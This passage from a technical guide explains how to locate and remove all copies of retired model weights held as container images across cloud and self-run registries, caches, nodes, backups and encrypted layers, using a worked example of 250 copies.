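      --query 'images[].imageManifest' --output text |
      grep -q "$WEIGHTS" && echo "$repo $image"
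  done
done
```

The team has to run the search for each weight digest, in every region and every account. The search may miss images in ECR's archive, which need a separate search.

The script goes through all repositories because the weights may have spread beyond the model's own. In January 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon ECR now supports cross-repository layer sharing* that repositories in one registry can share a stored layer if an administrator turns the feature on. If a tester then builds an image from the weights and some load-testing scripts and pushes it to a repository called `loadtest`, ECR can mount the weight layer it already has. The push then uploads only the scripts, so there is no 140 GB transfer for anyone to notice. Layers that are already mounted stay mounted even if the administrator later turns the feature off, according to AWS's *Blob mounting in Amazon ECR*.

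### Tags, manifests and layer data

Removing a tag, deleting a manifest and deleting the layer data are separate operations. Removing the tag leaves the image available by digest. Deleting the manifest prevents anyone from pulling the image in the normal way, but the 140 GB may remain on the registry's disk until garbage collection frees it. OCI sets no rules for garbage collection, so each registry decides when to run it. Atlassian's *Working with the container registry* gives a reason for not deleting layers immediately: another push may be about to use them.

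Distribution, an open-source registry program, collects garbage in two phases. It first reads all the manifests in the registry and marks every digest they refer to, then deletes any stored data whose digest it hasn't marked. Distribution's *Garbage collection* notes that this deletion can matter for security as well as disk space, when an owner needs to be sure that a layer is gone.

In the load-testing example, two manifests refer to the weights. The table shows what happens to each layer if the team starts with the server's manifest.

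| Action | Server code | Test scripts | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the server's manifest and collect garbage | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Delete the load test's manifest and collect again | Already gone | Deleted | Deleted |

Registries can also accept a request to delete a layer directly by its digest. In Distribution, this makes the layer unreadable through the registry's API and breaks any image that still needs it, but does not itself remove the weights from the disk. If a manifest still refers to the layer, the garbage collector marks the digest as in use and leaves the weights there.

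Distribution's garbage collector can delete layers from an upload in progress, so an administrator should put the registry in read-only mode or stop it before collecting garbage. Harbor avoids this problem by skipping anything uploaded in the past two hours, so people can keep using the registry during a run. A team testing the procedure with a newly pushed image therefore has to wait two hours before Harbor will delete its layers.

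Harbor also has an option to delete untagged images during garbage collection. This option removes old releases that a person might overlook, but it applies to the whole server, so it could delete another team's image that a deployment refers to only by digest. Deleting the listed manifests one by one is safer. The ORAS command `oras manifest delete` does this on any registry that accepts deletion requests.

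| Registry | Effect of removing the last tag | How the layer data goes |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | The manifest stays | An administrator runs `registry garbage-collect` |
| Harbor | The manifest stays, without a tag | An administrator starts or schedules garbage collection |
| Quay | The image becomes eligible for later removal | Automatically; there is no command to start it |
| Amazon ECR | ECR deletes the image | AWS handles it |
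| Azure Container Registry | The manifest stays unless a retention rule deletes it | Microsoft handles it |
| Google Artifact Registry | Depends on the command: `gcloud artifacts docker images delete` with a tag deletes the image | Google handles it |

The ECR entry comes from AWS's *Deleting an image in Amazon ECR*, which also explains that deleting an image by digest removes all its tags. On Google's registry, deleting a tagged image by digest fails unless the administrator adds the `--delete-tags` option, described in Google Cloud's *gcloud artifacts docker images delete*. A script that ignores this error could leave every tagged release in place.

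### Settings that delay or prevent deletion

Azure offers soft deletion, which keeps deleted images temporarily in case somebody deleted them by mistake. According to Microsoft's *Recover deleted artifacts with the soft delete policy in Azure Container Registry*, the feature is still in preview and keeps images for 7 days by default, though the administrator can choose any period from 1 to 90 days. During that time, anyone with the restore permission can bring the weights back, so the team should withdraw that permission along with the pull rights.

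Customers can't manually purge a soft-deleted image from an Azure registry. A daily job removes expired images using the current retention period, so shortening the period from 90 days to one should bring the deletion forward. Lengthening it delays removal. If an image was deleted five days ago under a seven-day period and somebody changes the period to 14 days, the image will stay until 14 days after its deletion. Soft deletion doesn't work with geo-replication, so a team that replicates its registry won't face this delay.

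Azure can also delete untagged manifests automatically, after a waiting period of up to 365 days (Microsoft, *Set a retention policy for untagged manifests*). A team that only removes the tags and relies on this policy could wait a year for the manifests to be deleted.

An archived image on ECR can look deleted even though it is still stored. A rule can archive images that nobody has pulled for a certain time. AWS's *Archiving an image* explains that pulling an archived image fails with error 404, the usual web response for something that doesn't exist. But the image still appears in ECR's listings with the status "ARCHIVED", and an administrator can typically restore it within 20 minutes, according to AWS's *Restoring an image*. Because ECR also replicates restored images, the team should change the replication rules before deleting anything.

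Automatic clean-up rules can't delete an image during its first 90 days in the archive. The team can delete it sooner with the `batch-delete-image` command, although AWS still charges for the full 90 days.

Google's registry has a setting called tag immutability, which protects releases by preventing anyone from moving a tag to another image. It also prevents tagged images from being deleted. Google Cloud's *Configure cleanup policies* also describes rules that keep a chosen number of recent versions of each image, and these override delete rules. Suppose the repository deletes images older than 100 days but keeps the five most recent versions of each. If the company released only three versions of the retired model, the clean-up never deletes them. The team has to turn off tag immutability and delete the three versions by hand.

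Harbor's retention rules can similarly keep more than the administrator intended. If an image has four tags and a rule keeps one of them, Harbor keeps the image and all four tags, according to its *Create Tag Retention Rules*.

Backups keep copies of the weights longest. A company that runs its own registry may have disk snapshots from before the deletion. If the registry stores its layers in a bucket that keeps old versions, the weights can also remain there after garbage collection. Restoring the registry from such a backup brings back the manifests as well, so the team should keep the list of deleted digests and search for them after every restore.

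On a managed service, the provider keeps its own backups. Google Cloud (2024) commits to deleting customer data within about 180 days of a request. This includes a possible recovery period of up to 30 days and generally about two months to clear the active systems. The rest is for backups to expire. If the company deletes the image on 1 October 2026, it can't assume the image is gone from Google's backups until about 30 March 2027.

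A thief is much more likely to find a forgotten disk snapshot in the company's own account than to reach Google's internal backups, so the company should deal with the snapshots first. The 180 days matter more for contracts, because a company that has promised to destroy a licensed model within 30 days may be unable to do so on a service that can take six months to delete data. It should settle this before uploading the weights.

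### The twelve copies that the clean-up missed

When the company in the running example retires its model, it still has a pull-through cache in every region. If each build machine has kept one copy, there are 250 copies in total.

| Stores | Copies | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Registries in Frankfurt, Ohio and Tokyo | 3 | 420 GB |
| Pull-through caches | 3 | 420 GB |
| 120 nodes, each with a downloaded and an unpacked copy | 240 | 33.6 TB |
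| Build machines | 4 | 560 GB |
| Total | 250 | 35 TB |

Suppose the team works through the steps and sees no error messages, but twelve copies remain, with 1.68 TB of weights.

| Remaining copies | Why the clean-up missed them | Check that finds them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the Tokyo registry | The image was in ECR's archive, so a test pull returned error 404 | List archived images in every region in the register |
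| 10 on five nodes | The nodes were switched off when the removal job ran | Compare the nodes that confirmed removal with the machine inventory and the download log |
| 1 on a build machine | The machine has two builders, and the team cleared only one | List the builders and check the cache of each one |

The local nodes pulled from a nearby cache, so the Tokyo replica went unused for months and a rule archived it while the model was still in service. This is the most serious of the three misses because someone with the right permissions could restore the replica from anywhere in 20 minutes. The five nodes hold ten times as many copies, but they are switched off.

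The team deletes the replica and clears the second builder the same day. Four of the five nodes rejoin the cluster within a week, and the clean-up job removes the weights as they start. The fifth was a leased server in the Tokyo data centre, and according to the inventory, it went back to the leasing company in June with its disks inside. In total, 248 copies have been removed, and the company can no longer reach two others.

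### Encrypting layers to protect leftover copies

Encrypting the image layers would have made some of these leftovers harmless. Before pushing the image, an engineer runs a tool that generates a random key and encrypts the weight layer with it. The tool then encrypts, or "wraps", this layer key separately with each named recipient's public key and stores the results in the manifest. A recipient, such as the group of nodes in one region, uses its private key to unwrap the layer key and then decrypts the weights.

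Registries, replicas and caches never need the private key. People who can pull the image but don't have the key get 140 GB of unreadable data. This goes further than cloud registries' own disk encryption, because the registry removes that encryption for anyone with permission to pull.

When the model is retired, its owner can destroy the keys, which makes the encrypted copies unreadable wherever they are. Google uses this technique, called cryptographic erasure, to delete data from its Cloud Storage service before the disks have been overwritten.

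Destroying keys makes leftover copies of an encrypted layer unreadable only if no usable key remains. Suppose the company wrapped the layer key with regional keys for Frankfurt, Ohio and Tokyo, and with an emergency key kept in a safe. If it destroys only the three regional keys, the emergency key can still decrypt the weights. Similarly, if an early release named a contractor as a recipient, removing the contractor from later manifests doesn't stop the contractor's private key from opening the layer with a saved copy of the early manifest.

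Each model should have its own key pairs. Otherwise, destroying the keys of a retired model would also lock the company out of images it still uses.

Encryption makes the search for copies slightly harder because the encrypted layer has a different digest from the plain one. Encrypting the same weights again normally uses a new random key, which produces another digest and adds another 140 GB to the registry. The engineer can avoid this by encrypting the weight layer once and reusing the encrypted layer in later releases. The retirement list then needs two digests, one for the encrypted layer and one for the plain layer that may remain on build machines.

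#### What decryption leaves on the node

containerd supports encrypted layers through an add-on described in containerd's *imgcrypt image encryption library and command line tool* (2024). In the example configuration that containerd gives for Kubernetes, the private keys are in a folder on the node. A decoder program takes in the encrypted layer and returns an ordinary archive, which containerd then unpacks for the container. The download stays encrypted, but the unpacked weights are plain files.

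The setting that discards downloads after unpacking doesn't help here. It deletes the encrypted copy and keeps the readable one.

The key folder is also a risk. nerdctl, a command-line program for containerd, needs no extra option to run an encrypted image once the private key is in that folder. An intruder with root access to the node can copy the key and use it elsewhere.

If the company had encrypted its model this way, the 250 copies would divide almost evenly.

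| Stores | Encrypted copies | Plain copies |
|---|---|---|
| Registries | 3 | 0 |
| Pull-through caches | 3 | 0 |
| Nodes | 120 | 120 |
| Build machines | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 126 | 124 |

Six of the twelve copies that the clean-up missed would have been encrypted, namely the replica in Tokyo and the downloads on the five offline nodes. But the nodes would also have had the private key on their disks. Until the team cleared them, the key would still exist, and anyone who took it from one of them could decrypt any encrypted copy they could reach, perhaps including the replica. The server at the leasing company would hold both the key and an unencrypted copy, so encryption would not have protected the model there.

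A separate key service can reduce this problem by giving a node the key only when it needs to unpack the image, without storing the key on disk. After the model is retired, the service refuses all requests for the key and the owner destroys it. The unpacked files on the nodes still need to be deleted.

#### Decryption inside a confidential virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine can keep the unencrypted copy away from the host, the physical machine it runs on. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host's administrator can't read it. The virtual machine pulls the encrypted image and sends the key service a signed statement from the processor to prove that it is running the approved software. The service then releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the image.

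The host stores only encrypted data if the virtual machine unpacks the weights into its protected memory or onto a disk that it encrypts with its own temporary key. That key is lost when the virtual machine stops, so a switched-off node holds no readable copy of the weights. The GPU needs similar protection because the weights are in its memory while the model runs.

This arrangement would have made the leased server harmless, as long as the processor's protection held. It doesn't stop an intruder who breaks into the model server inside the virtual machine, where the weights are readable.

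Ordinary layer encryption is worth the effort mainly when the image passes through registries or mirrors that other people control. If a company runs all of its registries and worries mainly about copies left on forgotten nodes, encryption adds key management without protecting the unpacked files. That company would do better to spend the money on clearing disks reliably, unless it is prepared to move its servers into confidential virtual machines.

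### What the team can claim

Trying to pull the image is the easiest check but the least reliable. A pull may fail because the image is gone, or because it is in ECR's archive or Azure's soft-deletion period. It also fails if the team tests with an account whose pull rights it has withdrawn, whether or not the weights are still there, so one account has to keep read access until the end of the process.

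A better test is to request the weight layer itself. FrostFS's *Add tag delete API* lists a registry request called HEAD, which returns information about a layer without downloading it. If an authorised account gets this information, the layer is still there. A 404 response shows that this repository no longer serves the layer, but the data could still be on the registry's disk, so the team needs other evidence too.

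| Store | Evidence of removal | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud registry | No active, archived or soft-deleted image contains the digest, and a log records the deletion | The provider's backups, until its deadline passes |
| Self-run registry or cache | The garbage collection log lists the digest, and the disk no longer has a file or folder with that name | Disk snapshots and old versions in storage buckets |
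| Nodes | Disk searches find nothing on any machine in the inventory, or a record shows that the disk was destroyed | Machines that are missing from the inventory |
| Build machines | Every builder's cache is clear, or a record shows that the disk was destroyed | Caches exported to places that nobody recorded |

In Azure, `az acr manifest list-metadata` lists the manifests remaining in a repository, and the portal shows soft-deleted images on a separate page. Google Cloud's `gcloud artifacts files list` lists the files stored in its registry, which may reveal a leftover layer more directly than a list of images.

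Logs show who deleted an image and when, but they can mislead. Google's registry records deletions made by clean-up rules only if the administrator has already turned on the right type of audit log. A dry run, which tests a rule without deleting anything, produces an entry with the same action name as a real deletion, `BatchDeleteVersions`, but with the `validateOnly` field set to true. An auditor who searches only for the action name could mistake a test for a real deletion. Harbor's history of garbage collection runs also includes dry runs, but a column identifies them.

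On AWS, the account's activity log, CloudTrail, records when someone archives or restores an image, according to AWS's *Amazon ECR introduces archive storage class for rarely accessed container images* (2025). The team should search this log for images restored during the clean-up.

An expiry date is weaker evidence than a log because the deletion may never have happened. A bug report on GitHub describes a pull-through cache running Distribution with deletion disabled. When a cached layer expired, Distribution removed the layer from its deletion list but left the data on the disk. Enabling deletion later didn't remove the data because the layer was no longer on the list. Checking the list would therefore have missed weights that a search of the disk would have found.

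Red Hat provides metrics that show whether Quay's garbage collection is running. They help explain a delay, but they don't prove that a particular layer is gone.

The company should record exactly what it found. In the example, the entry would include the model's digests, the date of the last search, the stores covered and how many known copies the team confirmed were removed (248 of 250). It would also list the leased server's serial number, its return date and the name of the person asking the leasing company to confirm that it wiped the disks. If the company used a managed registry, the entry would include the date by which the provider has promised to clear its backups.

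The count of 250 known copies comes from the register, the manifests and the machine inventory, so it leaves out any copy that appears in none of them. The team can find some of these missing copies by comparing the count with the download log. If 121 machines downloaded the weight layer from the caches but the inventory lists only 120, the team still has a machine to find. The comparison works only for stores that log downloads, and only as far back as the logs go.

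None of these steps can recall a copy that someone has already taken. If the log shows that an office laptop downloaded the weight layer in March, the team can ask for the laptop and wipe it, but can't confirm that nobody copied the file to another disk first.
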